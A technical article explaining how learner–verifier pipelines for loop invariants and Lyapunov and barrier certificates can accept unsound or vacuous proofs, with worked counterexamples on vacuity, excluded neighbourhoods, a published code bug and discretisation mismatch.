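# How unsound certificates have been accepted in learner–verifier pipelines

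## How a learned certificate is meant to prove a claim

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program or a controlled machine behaves as specified in every case. A loop may run any number of times and a drone may start from infinitely many positions, so nobody can check the cases one by one. The usual solution is a certificate, an object (most often a formula or a function) that must satisfy stated conditions. If those conditions hold everywhere required, they imply the claim. The conditions concern a single step of the system, or its direction of motion at a single state, so a computer can check them without following any run from start to finish.

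Finding a certificate is the hard part. Kamath, Senthilnathan and colleagues (2023) note in *Finding Inductive Loop Invariants using Large Language Models* that the problem is undecidable for program loops, so no algorithm solves every instance of it. In control theory, engineers usually built certificates by hand from what they knew of the system's physics. In a learner–verifier pipeline, the learner, an untrusted program and often a neural network or a language model, proposes a certificate. The verifier, a separate program, decides whether the proposal meets its conditions. A verifier is sound if whatever it accepts is true.

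### The loop

A user first specifies the claim, a model of the system and the type of certificate. The learner then fits a candidate to a finite set of sample points. If the candidate is a neural network, training lowers a penalty that measures how badly the certificate's conditions fail at those points. Meeting the conditions at the samples doesn't prove that they hold between them, so the verifier has to check the candidate over the whole domain.

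Each condition has the form "for every state z, if P(z) holds then Q(z) holds", and the verifier looks for an exception, a state where P(z) is true and Q(z) is false. An encoding step translates the claim, the system and the certificate into the formula or network that a solver receives. The solver has three possible answers:

- SAT (satisfiable): a violation exists. The solver normally supplies one, and this counterexample goes back to the learner, which adds it to the samples and tries again.
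- UNSAT (unsatisfiable): no violation exists anywhere in the domain. The conditions hold and the loop ends.
- Unknown: the solver ran out of time or could not decide. Nothing follows in either direction.

*Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020) describes one such run, which took three rounds. In each of the first two, the solver found a counterexample and the network was retrained with that point included. In the third, the solver found none. In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) admits that pairing an imprecise learner with a formal verifier is unintuitive and is surprised by how many problems it solves. In *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020) started from 500 or 1,000 samples on eight test systems, and seven needed no more than two rounds.

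The loop tolerates a spurious counterexample much better than a false UNSAT, which stops the search and leaves no chance to correct the error. dReal, one of the solvers that Peruffo and colleagues used, can return a "δ-sat" answer, a point that violates the conditions only when the formula is loosened slightly. They accept these spurious counterexamples because each one only gives the learner another training point.

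An example in *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows how a careful pipeline handles an unknown result from its solvers. A language model proposed a controller and a certificate meant to keep a two-dimensional system out of an unsafe disc, which gave four conditions to check. Solvers settled three. The fourth contained a cosine, which two of the solvers do not support. dReal requires bounded variables, and the variables in this condition were unbounded. The last solver, cvc5, timed out after 30 seconds. LLM2Cert treated the condition as open and passed it to Lean, a proof assistant in which a small proof checker examines every finished proof. The third attempt at a proof succeeded. Inconclusive solver results were not rare. Of the 296 conditions behind the 81 certificates that LLM2Cert accepted, the solvers returned δ-sat for 8 and timed out on 13.

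### Conditions for three kinds of certificate

A loop invariant is a statement about a program's variables at the top of a loop. Write P for what is true before the loop, T for the test that keeps it running, and Q for the desired result. An inductive invariant I has to meet three conditions:

1. Initiation: P implies I.
2. Preservation: if I and T hold and the loop body runs once, I holds again.
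3. Sufficiency: if I holds and T does not, then Q holds.

The first two conditions make I true on every pass, by induction, and the third turns that into the result on exit.

Kamath and colleagues give a loop small enough to work through by hand. It starts with x = n, y = 0 and n ≥ 0. While x > 0, it subtracts one from x and adds one to y. The claim is that y = n when the loop ends.

Suppose the learner first proposes x + y = n. Initiation holds because n + 0 = n, and preservation holds because (x − 1) + (y + 1) = x + y. Sufficiency fails, and a solver might return the counterexample x = −1, y = 6, n = 5. These values satisfy x + y = n, and the loop stops because x is not positive, but y does not equal n. The program never reaches that state, but the proposed invariant does not exclude it.

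So the learner adds x ≥ 0. Initiation still holds because n ≥ 0. Preservation holds because the body runs only when x > 0, and subtracting 1 from a positive integer leaves at least 0. On exit, x ≥ 0 and x is not positive, so x = 0 and y = n. All three searches for a violation now return UNSAT.

For a system that moves through space, a common claim is that it settles at a resting point, its equilibrium x\*. A Lyapunov function V plays the part of stored energy that drains away. In discrete time, where f takes each state to the next, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, require for every state x in a region S:

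- V(x\*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 if x is not x\*;
- V(f(x)) − V(x) ≤ −κV(x), for a fixed κ between 0 and 1.

After t steps V is then at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value, so it shrinks towards zero. This bound applies only if the system stays inside S, where the conditions hold. Yang and colleagues take S to be the part of a box in which V(x) is below some value ρ (a sublevel set of V cut off by the box), and they also require the next state from any state in S to lie in the box. Since V never rises, it is still below ρ at the next state, which is therefore in S. Every state in S therefore belongs to the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system converges to x\*. Their simplest example has f(x) = 0.9x and V(x) equal to the squared distance from the origin. Each step multiplies V by 0.81, which is below the limit of 0.9 for κ = 0.1.

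A barrier function B addresses safety instead: its sign separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. In continuous time, with dx/dt = f(x), *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020) gives the conditions as:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state;
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state;
- ∇B(x) · f(x) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0.

The expression in the last line is the rate at which B changes as the system moves. To reach an unsafe state, a trajectory that starts where B ≤ 0 would have to cross the boundary B = 0 with B increasing, but B is decreasing there. *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018) describes such a function as an inductive invariant for continuous time. The analogy is close because "B(x) ≤ 0" holds at the start, remains true as the system moves, and rules out the unsafe states.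 Some works, including *LLM2Cert*, reverse the signs.

The last condition needs its strict inequality. Peruffo and colleagues print ≤ there, which is not sufficient. Suppose a point moves along a line with dx/dt = 1, and let B(x) = x³. The rate of change of B is 3x², which is zero at x = 0, the only place where B = 0, so the weaker condition holds. Yet the point travels from x = −1, where B is negative, to x = 1, where B is positive. Their training does push the rate below zero, but the solver is given a formula that makes it search only for a rate above zero, so an UNSAT answer does not rule out this kind of crossing. The printed theorem therefore has a gap, but that is not evidence that any of their eight barrier functions fails.

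All of these conditions are sufficient, and none of the searches is exhaustive. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) notes that failure to find a barrier does not show that the system is unsafe.

### How verifiers handle neural networks

When the certificate or the controller is a neural network, general-purpose solvers often struggle with the size of the formula. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) says that most modern neural network verifiers instead combine bound propagation with case splitting, an approach known as branch-and-bound.

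Bound propagation starts from a range for each input and computes, layer by layer, a range that is guaranteed to contain each neuron's value. The ranges are usually too wide, because the method ignores some of the dependence between neurons, but a range that is too wide can't lead it to prove a false claim. Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1 that adds ReLU(x) to ReLU(−x), where ReLU passes a positive number through and replaces a negative one with 0. The claim is that the sum stays below 1.5. Each unit ranges from 0 to 1, so simple interval bounds allow a sum of up to 2 and fail to prove the claim, although the true maximum is 1. An upper bound below 1.5 would have proved it. Better verifiers bound each neuron with linear functions of the inputs instead of plain ranges, which keeps more of the dependence.

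Branch-and-bound splits an undecided problem into pieces and bounds each piece again. In the example, splitting at x = 0 proves the claim. The second unit outputs 0 for x ≥ 0 and the first outputs 0 for x ≤ 0, so the sum is at most 1 on both halves. The procedure ends with a proof when the bounds settle every piece, or with a counterexample when it finds an input that violates the claim. A verifier can split the range of the inputs or, as in *Beta-CROWN* (2021), split on whether a chosen ReLU is on or off. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) notes that splitting the inputs becomes inefficient when there are many of them. Once the splits have fixed every ReLU, the network reduces to a single affine map (a linear function plus a constant), which is easy to check. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which came first in the competition described in *The 7th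 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), uses branch-and-bound. Yang and colleagues use it to check their Lyapunov condition and split the box of states, preferably at the equilibrium, where the required decrease shrinks to zero and loose bounds are least useful. If the verifier wrongly closes even one piece, the proof can hide a violation.

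### Why the learner need not be trusted, and what that takes for granted

The proofs above hold whether a control theorist derived the certificate or a language model guessed it. If the conditions imply the claim and a sound verifier has established the conditions, the claim is true. An unreliable learner wastes time and may never produce a certificate that passes, but it cannot get a false claim accepted.

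*LEMUR* (Wu, Barrett and Narodytska, 2023) turns this into a theorem for program verification. A language model suggests properties that might help to prove a goal, and LEMUR treats each suggestion as an assumption until the verifier has proved it. The verifier returns true, false or unknown. If it is sound, the original property holds in every execution of the program whenever LEMUR reports success. In the paper's running example, a loop keeps adding 4 to a variable x that starts at 0, and the goal is to show that x never equals 30. The suggestion "x is even" is true but too weak to prove this, while "x is divisible by 4" is sufficient and easy to prove. The paper reports that 19 of 24 tools in a software verification contest failed on a similar task, so the model's suggestions are useful even though the proof does not depend on trusting them.

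The argument is correct, but it requires trusting everything except the learner, which includes much more than the solver. Cao and colleagues separate the theorem that the conditions imply the property from the check that a candidate meets the conditions, and they also prove the theorems in Lean. The full chain from the claim to the running system has six links.

Someone has to state the right claim. The loop proof above shows that y = n if the loop ends, but not that it ends. A barrier proof usually covers a trajectory only while it stays inside the modelled domain. A certificate can also pass because a condition is vacuous, meaning it holds only because it constrains nothing. The conditions must also be sufficient for the claim, and the x³ example shows that a single symbol can determine whether they are.

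The encoding must pass those conditions to the solver unchanged. Researchers often leave out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium or replace a sine with a polynomial, and Cao and colleagues warn that such steps can change the proposition the verifier certifies. The solver must also be correct, at least when it returns UNSAT. This is hard to achieve in programs of this size, and competition records contain wrong verdicts. One difficulty is that many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, as Ladner and colleagues observe, while the tools and the networks compute with rounded ones.

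A person or script must also interpret the solver's verdict correctly. This is easy to get wrong because the solver is given a description of failure. In the competition's format, the specification defines a counterexample, so "unsatisfiable" means that no counterexample exists and the claim holds. A script that swaps "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable", or counts a timeout as "no violation found", accepts a claim that has not been proved.

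Finally, the model has to match the running system. Abate stresses that the proof conditions depend on the given model, and models of physical systems often contain parameters that nobody knows exactly. Even the small loop is modeled with integers that never overflow. This is harmless because x and y stay between 0 and n, but a loop that counts upward without limit would eventually overflow on a real machine.

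If any of these links has a gap, the learner's behaviour also matters again. The loop keeps producing candidates until the verifier accepts one, so it stops even if the accepted certificate is false.

| Link in the chain | Failure |
|---|---|
| Right claim | Misstated or empty claim: the proof is valid but establishes something else, or next to nothing |
| Sufficient conditions | Insufficient conditions: they all hold and the claim is still false |
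| Faithful encoding | Encoding error: the solver receives a different problem |
| Correct solver | False UNSAT: a violation exists and the solver denies it |
| Correctly read verdict | Misread verdict: SAT, unknown or a timeout passes for proof |
| Model that matches the running system | Model mismatch: the proof holds for the model and fails for the system |

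## Certificates that pass every condition and prove little or nothing

A condition of the form "if P(z) holds then Q(z) holds" is vacuously true for every state when no state satisfies P. The solver correctly returns UNSAT because it finds no violation, but this result proves nothing about the system.

The small examples below, which a reader can check by hand, show that a certificate can pass every condition and still prove little or nothing. They don't show how often this happens in practice, and there is much less evidence about that.

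### Conditions with nothing to constrain

The formula "false", which no state satisfies, can be proposed as a loop invariant. It meets preservation and sufficiency automatically, because both conditions assume that the invariant holds. It meets initiation only if the precondition P implies "false", which happens exactly when P is contradictory.

The earlier loop subtracts from x and adds to y. If its precondition requires n ≥ 0 and someone adapting the code from another version adds n < 0, the invariant "false" then passes all three conditions and proves that y = n on exit. It also proves that y = n + 1. A learner that also writes the specification could introduce such a contradiction by itself.

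A proof can be empty even when the precondition is sensible. Suppose a loop's test is "true", so the loop never ends, and the learner proposes the invariant "true". Initiation and preservation hold. Sufficiency only concerns states in which the test fails, and there are none, so it holds for any result Q. The proof rule is meant to work this way. In *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026), Q has to hold after the loop only if the loop terminates. Someone who sees "verified" next to Q may not have that condition in mind.

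Barrier functions can pass vacuously in much the same way. If the encoding leaves the unsafe set empty, the constant function B = −1 passes because it is negative at every initial state, there is no unsafe state to check, and it never equals 0. If the initial set is empty instead, B = 1 passes. Both constants work for any dynamics, including those of a car driving straight at a wall.

A mix-up of units could leave no unsafe states for the certificate to exclude. Suppose a pendulum model covers angles from −π to π radians, and the specification marks angles above 30 as unsafe, where 30 was meant in degrees. If 30 is read as radians, it lies outside the domain, so no state in the domain is unsafe.

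A constant barrier is usually ruled out when the initial and unsafe sets are both nonempty. If the domain is connected and contains at least one initial state and one unsafe state, and B is continuous, then B must equal 0 somewhere. The third condition, that B must be falling wherever it equals 0, therefore applies somewhere. This matters for methods that look for the zero-level set explicitly. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) encloses that set, encloses the rate of change of B on each part of it, and trains until the total loss is zero. If B is never zero, the third condition adds nothing to such a loss. The paper measures success by the share of ten random initialisations that end in a valid barrier, and this share would probably be very high on a problem with an empty unsafe set.

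### A level set that contains no points

For Lyapunov functions, the emptiness can come from a number that the pipeline chooses. Yang and colleagues certify the set S of states in a box where V(x) < ρ. Many verifiers can't directly search a region whose shape depends on V, so their Theorem 3.3 turns the requirement into a condition on the whole box. Write f for the closed loop, meaning the system together with its controller. For every state x in the box, at least one of these must hold:

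- V(f(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and f(x) lies in the box;
- V(x) ≥ ρ.

States outside S satisfy the condition through the second line. That line is false inside S, so the first line must hold there, which keeps every later state in S and shrinks V towards zero. If the box is bounded and V is continuous and zero only at the equilibrium, the state must then converge to the equilibrium.

When ρ = 0, the second line exempts every state in the box, because V(x) ≥ 0 everywhere. The condition therefore holds for every controller and every system, including one that sends x to 10x. The certified set is empty, because no state has V(x) < 0.

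As printed, the theorem also concludes that the closed loop is Lyapunov stable, which is false for x → 10x. The theorem needs to assume that ρ > 0. Yang and colleagues' problem statement implies this condition by asking for a set that contains the equilibrium, but the formula they give the verifier omits it. With any positive ρ, the set contains the equilibrium and some neighbourhood of it, although that neighbourhood may be too small to be useful.

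The search for ρ also needs care. The algorithm starts from an estimate and divides it by a fixed factor each time verification fails. For x → 10x, no positive ρ can pass, but on a computer repeated halving eventually rounds ρ to exactly 0, which does pass. In practice, someone would presumably stop the run long before then.

A smaller error is easier to trigger. Once the algorithm has a value that passes and one that fails, it narrows the gap by bisection. The printed version then returns the last value it tried, which the verifier may have just rejected. Returning the largest value that passed would be safe. These two values differ by no more than the search tolerance, and the error may exist only in the pseudocode.

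Yang and colleagues train the learner to avoid an empty region S. They pick some states that they want S to cover and penalise the learner whenever V/ρ exceeds 1 at any of them, so a tiny ρ incurs a large penalty. But this penalty is used only in training and is not part of the proof. Readers also can't judge the size of the region from ρ alone, because multiplying both V and ρ by 1,000 leaves S unchanged. For a successful verification to mean much, authors have to report the certified volume or something equally concrete.

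### The two-step method and its repair

Theorem 3.3 replaces an older two-step method. The first step verifies that V decreases over the entire box. The second finds m, the minimum of V on the edge of the box, and certifies every state in the box where V is below m.

Yang and colleagues argue that the two-step method certifies too little, and that requiring decrease over a whole box can be too strict. For the system x → 0.9x on a square with sides of length 2, their theorem certifies the whole square, with area 4, while the two-step method certifies only the inscribed disc, with area 3.14. When they required decrease over a whole box for a quadrotor in two dimensions, a gradient-based search could always find violations during training.

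Their other, more serious complaint is that the two-step region is not guaranteed to be invariant, so a trajectory that starts inside it might leave. They give no counterexample, so the claim is worth testing.

In one example, the box is [−1, 1], V(x) = x²/(1 + x⁴), and the system sends x to x/2 if |x| ≤ 0.4 and to 10x otherwise. V is zero only at x = 0, and every transition from any other state reduces it by at least 60%, so the first step of the method succeeds. V equals 0.5 on the edge of the box and is lower everywhere inside, so the second step certifies every state strictly between −1 and 1.

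But a state that starts at 0.5 moves to 5, then to 50, and never comes back. V still falls, from 0.235 to 0.040 to 0.0004, because it is small both near the origin and far from it. Outside a bounded region, a V that shrinks to zero doesn't force the state towards the equilibrium. *Deductive Stability Proofs for Ordinary Differential Equations* (2020) gives a related warning about proving that a set, rather than a point, is stable. Two standard proof rules assume that the set is closed and bounded, and they would be unsound for one axis of a rotating rigid body, because the axis is unbounded.

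Theorem 3.3 gives a correct result for the jumping system. Every state in the box beyond 0.4 leaves the box, so ρ can be at most V(0.4), about 0.156. The certified set is then −0.4 < x < 0.4, which is the true region of attraction without its two endpoints. The two-step method had certified a region two and a half times as long.

Yang and colleagues assume that the system is continuous, but this one jumps at ±0.4. Continuity does help, but only for part of the region.

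The states in the box with V below m may form several separate pieces. Let C be the piece that contains the equilibrium. C is connected and the map is continuous, so the image of C is also connected. The image contains the equilibrium, which maps to itself. Every state in the image has V below m, so the image can't touch the edge of the box, where V is at least m. A connected set that contains a point inside the box and doesn't touch its edge lies entirely inside. The image therefore lies in C, and no trajectory that starts in C can leave it.

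The other pieces have no such protection, because their images need not contain the equilibrium. A second example on the box [−1, 1] makes use of this. Join the following values with straight lines:

| x | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V(x) | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| f(x) | −2 | −0.5 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Both functions are continuous, and small ReLU networks can represent them exactly. Every step from a state in the box at least halves V. V equals 1 on the edge of the box, so the two-step method certifies all states in the box where V is below 1. These states form two intervals, from −1 to 0.125 and from about 0.714 to 1. The second interval contains 0.75, but from there the system jumps to −2 and stays there. Yang and colleagues' claim is therefore right, even under their own assumption of continuity.

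For a continuous system, it is enough to discard every piece except the one containing the equilibrium. In this example, that leaves the states from −1 to 0.125, all of which converge. This region is twice as long as the one from Theorem 3.3, where the dip at 0.75 prevents ρ from rising above 0.5. Isolating one piece is easy on a line but much harder in eight dimensions, and the theorem doesn't require it. A quadratic V doesn't require it either, because each of its sublevel sets is a single ellipsoid.

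Continuous time is different because a trajectory can't jump. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2023) relies on this. If the certified set does not touch the boundary of the domain, a trajectory that starts in the set would have to cross the set's boundary before leaving the domain, and it can't because V is falling there. The set also can't have extra pieces that don't contain the equilibrium if V is smooth and falls everywhere except at the equilibrium, because such a piece would contain a lowest point of V, where the gradient is zero and V can't be falling.

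Yang and colleagues name *Neural Lyapunov Control* among the works that use the two-step approach. That paper covers continuous-time systems, so their complaint about invariance does not apply to it. But the complaint applies to discrete-time methods, including one they call DITL, which Wu, Clark, Kantaros and Vorobeychik published in 2023. Even there, the complaint only establishes a gap in the argument. To show that a particular published region is wrong, someone would still have to find a trajectory that escapes it.

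### The hole around the equilibrium

A Lyapunov function and its rate of change are both zero at the equilibrium and tiny close to it. dReal returns δ-sat when a loosened version of the formula can be satisfied. The equilibrium satisfies that version however small δ is, so dReal keeps returning a spurious counterexample.

In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) avoid this by searching for violations only where the sum of the squared coordinates is at least ε. They call disturbances inside the excluded ball physically insignificant and note that the ball does not affect the level sets outside it. They still say that a system that passes is provably stable.

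Checking the Lyapunov conditions only outside a small ball around an equilibrium does not prove that the equilibrium is stable. Consider dx/dt = 0.0001x − x³ with V(x) = x². The rate of change of V is 2x²(0.0001 − x²), which is negative whenever |x| is above 0.01. With ε = 0.0004, the excluded ball has radius 0.02, so there is no violation outside it and the solver correctly returns UNSAT. Yet the equilibrium at 0 is unstable, since a state that starts at 0.001 drifts outwards and settles at 0.01.

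The conditions outside the ball do show that trajectories end up close to the equilibrium, but how close depends on V as well as on the ball. A trajectory may enter the ball and leave it again, with V as high as its maximum over the ball. V then falls until the trajectory re-enters, so the trajectory stays in the smallest sublevel set that contains the ball, provided that set lies within the domain. If V(x, y) = x² + 100y² and the radius is 0.02, that set extends to 0.2 along the x-axis, ten times as far as the ball.

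Researchers use a weaker notion, ε-stability, for cases like this. It requires that, for any chosen distance of at least ε, trajectories that start close enough to the equilibrium stay within that distance of it. *Deductive Stability Proofs for Ordinary Differential Equations* expresses ε-stability in a formal logic as an instance of a more general form of stability. As the elongated V shows, ε may have to be larger than the radius of the excluded ball. For a hovering drone, this guarantee may be enough, as long as whoever uses the result knows about the ε.

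It is often possible to close the hole. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions*, do it with linearisation, a much older tool. Close to its equilibrium, a smooth system is nearly linear, so they write it as dx/dt = Ax + g(x), where the remainder g shrinks faster than x. The proof then goes as follows:

1. If the linear part is exponentially stable, choose a positive definite matrix Q and solve PA + AᵀP = −Q for P. The function xᵀPx is a Lyapunov function for the linear part.
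2. For the full system, the rate of change of this function is −xᵀQx + 2xᵀPg(x). It stays negative away from the origin if 2xᵀPg(x) ≤ r‖x‖² for some r below the smallest eigenvalue of Q.
3. dReal struggles with that inequality because both sides are zero at the origin. By the mean value theorem, it is enough to show that 2‖P·Dg(x)‖ ≤ r on a sublevel set of xᵀPx, where Dg is the matrix of derivatives of g.

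At the origin, the left side of the last inequality is 0 and the right side is r. This gap leaves room for numerical error, and the solver can check the whole neighbourhood without excluding any part of it.

One of their scalar systems is dx/dt = −x + x³, where A = −1 and g(x) = x³. With Q = 1, P is 1/2 and the inequality becomes 3x² ≤ r. For r = 0.9999, it holds up to |x| of about 0.577, so every state in that range converges to 0, including those arbitrarily close to it. The true region of attraction is |x| < 1, so the mean value step certifies only part of it, but it leaves no gap in the proof.

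The unstable example above fails at the first step because its linear part, 0.0001x, grows. The system dx/dt = −x³ also fails at that step, even though it is stable, because it has no linear part. Linearisation can't certify a system like that, but it won't certify a false claim about it either.

The learned function then only has to bring trajectories from further out into this verified core. *LyZNet* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2024) describes a Python tool that does this with four sets. A quadratic function gives the core and a larger set from which every trajectory reaches the core. A neural network gives an inner set, contained in the larger quadratic set, and an outer set from which trajectories reach the inner set. The tool also verifies that all four sets lie in the interior of the domain, which the continuous-time argument requires.

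### An unchecked region in published code

It is hard to find a published learned certificate that anyone has shown to be entirely vacuous. This is only weak evidence that none exist, because a verifier gives a vacuous certificate the same verdict as a good one. The closest documented case involves DITL's six-dimensional model of a vertical takeoff and landing aircraft.

DITL was supposed to check every state whose largest coordinate, in absolute value, lies between 0.1 and 1. These states form a box with a small cube around the equilibrium removed. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues report that the code applied the lower limit to the smallest coordinate instead of the largest. It therefore skipped every state with at least one coordinate within 0.1 of zero.

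In six dimensions, the intended region fills all but a millionth of the box, but the region in the code fills only 0.9⁶ of it, or about 53%. The code skips, for example, any state in which the aircraft is out of position but momentarily level. The checked region is 64 separate blocks, one for each combination of signs, with unchecked states between them.

Yang and colleagues noticed the error by inspecting the code, which they were using to compare verification times. They could reproduce the published results with a version from 10 December 2023 that contained the error. The 29 December version corrected the region, but they could not finish training this model with it. To compare speed fairly, they ran both verifiers on the incomplete region, where theirs took 217 seconds and DITL's took 1,935.

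The verifier checked about half of the box, so the certificate was not vacuous, but it did not establish what it claimed. Yang and colleagues do not report a skipped state where the decrease condition fails, so the original certificate could conceivably be valid. The trouble with retraining suggests only that the skipped states were difficult. The solver's output would not have revealed the error, because the solver had correctly solved the problem it was given.

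### Checks for vacuity

The easiest check is to have the same solver search for a state that satisfies P alone. The answer should be SAT, and UNSAT means that the condition is vacuous. For a loop, the solver should find a state that satisfies the precondition, one where the invariant holds and the loop continues, and one where the invariant holds and the loop exits. For a barrier function, it should find an initial state and an unsafe state inside the domain. For a Lyapunov function, it should find a state other than the equilibrium with V below ρ.

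Someone should also look at the states the check returns. In the pendulum example, suppose the specification had marked angles above 3 degrees as unsafe, but the 3 was read as radians. The domain ends at 3.14 radians, so it would still contain a thin sliver of states marked unsafe, and the check would pass. A person who saw that the first unsafe angle was 3 radians, with the pendulum almost upside down, would probably notice the mistake.

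Reporting the certified volume shows how much a certificate achieves. Yang and colleagues note that the volume of their region has no closed formula, but it is easy to estimate roughly by drawing random states from the box and counting the share with V below ρ. When the true region of attraction is known, comparing the certified region with it is more informative. In *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions*, Liu and colleagues trained nine networks on the reversed Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-dimensional test system. All nine passed verification, certifying between 84.93% and 96.31% of the true region's volume. In higher dimensions, volume can make a certificate look weaker than it is. A box-shaped region half as wide as the domain in each of eight dimensions fills only 0.4% of it, so it helps to report the widths as well.

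A large certified region is no evidence that the certificate is correct. The two-step method certified the whole interior of the box for the jumping system, and it was wrong about most of that region. A developer can expose such errors by giving the pipeline deliberately broken systems that it must reject. If it accepts x → 10x as stable with V(x) = x², some part of its check is vacuous.

Each broken system has to test for a specific fault. Reversing the aircraft's controls would probably have caused violations all over the box, and the faulty DITL code would then have rejected the system and appeared to work. A better test is a system that violates the conditions only where one coordinate is close to zero, which that code would have accepted. The system dx/dt = 0.0001x − x³ tests whether a pipeline reports stability after leaving a ball around the origin unchecked, and the jumping system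 tests how the pipeline chooses its region of attraction.

Ordinary benchmarks can be too easy to expose an unsound method. In *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*, Liu and colleagues examine an inverted pendulum with a fixed linear controller, which many papers have used to compare certified regions of attraction. Using the linearisation method, dReal confirmed in less than a millisecond that the pendulum converges from every starting state. Any region certified for that pendulum will therefore contain only states that converge, even if the method computed the region badly.

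## Certificates proved for a model that differs from the running system

A certificate for a drone or a pendulum is a theorem about equations that model it. Researchers usually simplify those equations until a verifier can handle them, then run the controller on a machine whose dynamics differ from the simplified model. A proof can therefore be correct for every state in a large region and still predict the machine's behavior poorly.

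Four simplifications matter most. The model may represent continuous motion as discrete steps, include a controller that reacts at every instant when the real one updates its command at intervals, use a fitted neural network instead of the equations of motion, or use the exact state instead of sensor readings. Analysis on paper can show that each simplification can turn a valid proof into a false claim about the machine, but finding out whether that has happened in a particular case usually takes a simulation of the original equations or a test on hardware. Rounding differences between the verifier and the deployed network are a separate problem, which researchers have studied with attack experiments.

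### Steps in place of continuous motion

Cao and colleagues write the continuous-time and discrete-time conditions side by side, and a function that passes one set can fail the other.

Suppose a point moves anticlockwise round a circle of radius 1, once per second, starting from (1, 0), and the unsafe state is (−1, 0). A model that samples the position once a second maps every state to itself. Let B be the horizontal coordinate. In Cao and colleagues' sign convention, B must be non-negative at the start and negative at the unsafe state, and any state with B ≥ 0 must lead to another such state. B meets these conditions for the sampled model, which gives the exact position at every sample, but the point still passes through (−1, 0) halfway between samples. B fails the continuous-time condition because it is 0 and decreasing at the top of the circle.

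Most discrete-time models are inexact even at the recorded moments. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) convert continuous-time test systems to discrete time. Following earlier work, including that of Yang and colleagues, they use a step of 0.05 seconds for most systems and 0.01 seconds for the two-dimensional quadrotor and for controllers that receive only sensor outputs. Their pendulum model uses Euler's method, which assumes that the rate of change at the start of a step lasts for the whole step.

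The Euler model is noticeably wrong at high speed. The box for the pendulum allows up to 12 radians per second, fast enough to turn about 34 degrees in one step of a twentieth of a second. If the pendulum passes the upright position at that speed with no torque, the Euler model slows it to 10.4 radians per second after one step. Solving the continuous equation with the same mass, length and friction gives about 10.8. Euler's method overstates the friction and misses the pull of gravity, which is zero at the start of the step and grows as the pendulum tips over. The proof therefore covers a model whose speed can differ from the pendulum's by several per cent after one step. This doesn't show that any certificate for the pendulum is false, since the controller may have torque to spare.

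Researchers have a practical reason to accept this mismatch. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025), which stays in continuous time, notes that verification in that setting has to handle products with the network's derivatives, and that earlier continuous-time work mostly relied on solvers such as dReal.

One can also keep the steps and account for what happens between them. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) uses a finite number of recorded trajectories and bounds the difference between the true rate of change of B and the average rate between two records. For a simple bound of this kind, suppose the rate itself changes by at most M per second and the records are h seconds apart. The average rate over an interval equals the true rate at some moment within it, so the true rate never exceeds the average by more than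 Mh. If B has to fall, the recorded average must therefore be below −Mh, not just below 0. Halving the interval halves this margin but requires twice as many records.

### Commands held between updates

A digital controller reads the state, computes a command and holds it until the next reading. Continuous-time certificates usually ignore the hold, and Euler models treat it badly. Both mistakes show up in a system with one variable:

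dx/dt = x + u, with u = −2.5x.

Without control, x grows by a factor of about 2.7 every second. If the controller reacts at every instant, the system becomes dx/dt = −1.5x. The rate of change of V = x² is then −3x², so V is a valid Lyapunov function and x converges to 0.

If the controller updates once a second, the Euler model with a one-second step maps x to x + (x − 2.5x) = −0.5x. Each step divides V = x² by 4, so V certifies this model too.

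The real system does something else. Starting from x₀, the command stays at −2.5x₀ for the whole second, and the exact solution during that second is

x(t) = (2.5 − 1.5eᵗ)x₀.

At t = 1 the factor is about −1.58. A state that starts at 1 goes to −1.58, then 2.49, then −3.93, and diverges. The state first reaches zero after 0.51 seconds, but the controller keeps pushing in the same direction for the remaining half second.

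For a hold of h seconds, the system converges only if 2.5 − 1.5eʰ lies between −1 and 1. It is below 1 for every positive h, but above −1 only when h is less than ln(7/3), or about 0.85 seconds. The Euler factor, 1 − 1.5h, stays between −1 and 1 up to about 1.33 seconds, so for any hold between those two limits the Euler model converges but the real system diverges.

| Hold (seconds) | Euler factor per step | Exact factor per step |
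|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.925 | 0.923 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | −0.20 | −0.84 |
| 1.0 | −0.50 | −1.58 |
| 1.3 | −0.95 | −3.00 |

With u = −kx and k above 1, the controller must hold each input for less than ln((k + 1)/(k − 1)) seconds, which is 0.20 seconds for k = 10. A larger k makes V fall faster in the continuous-time proof, but the running controller then needs more frequent updates.

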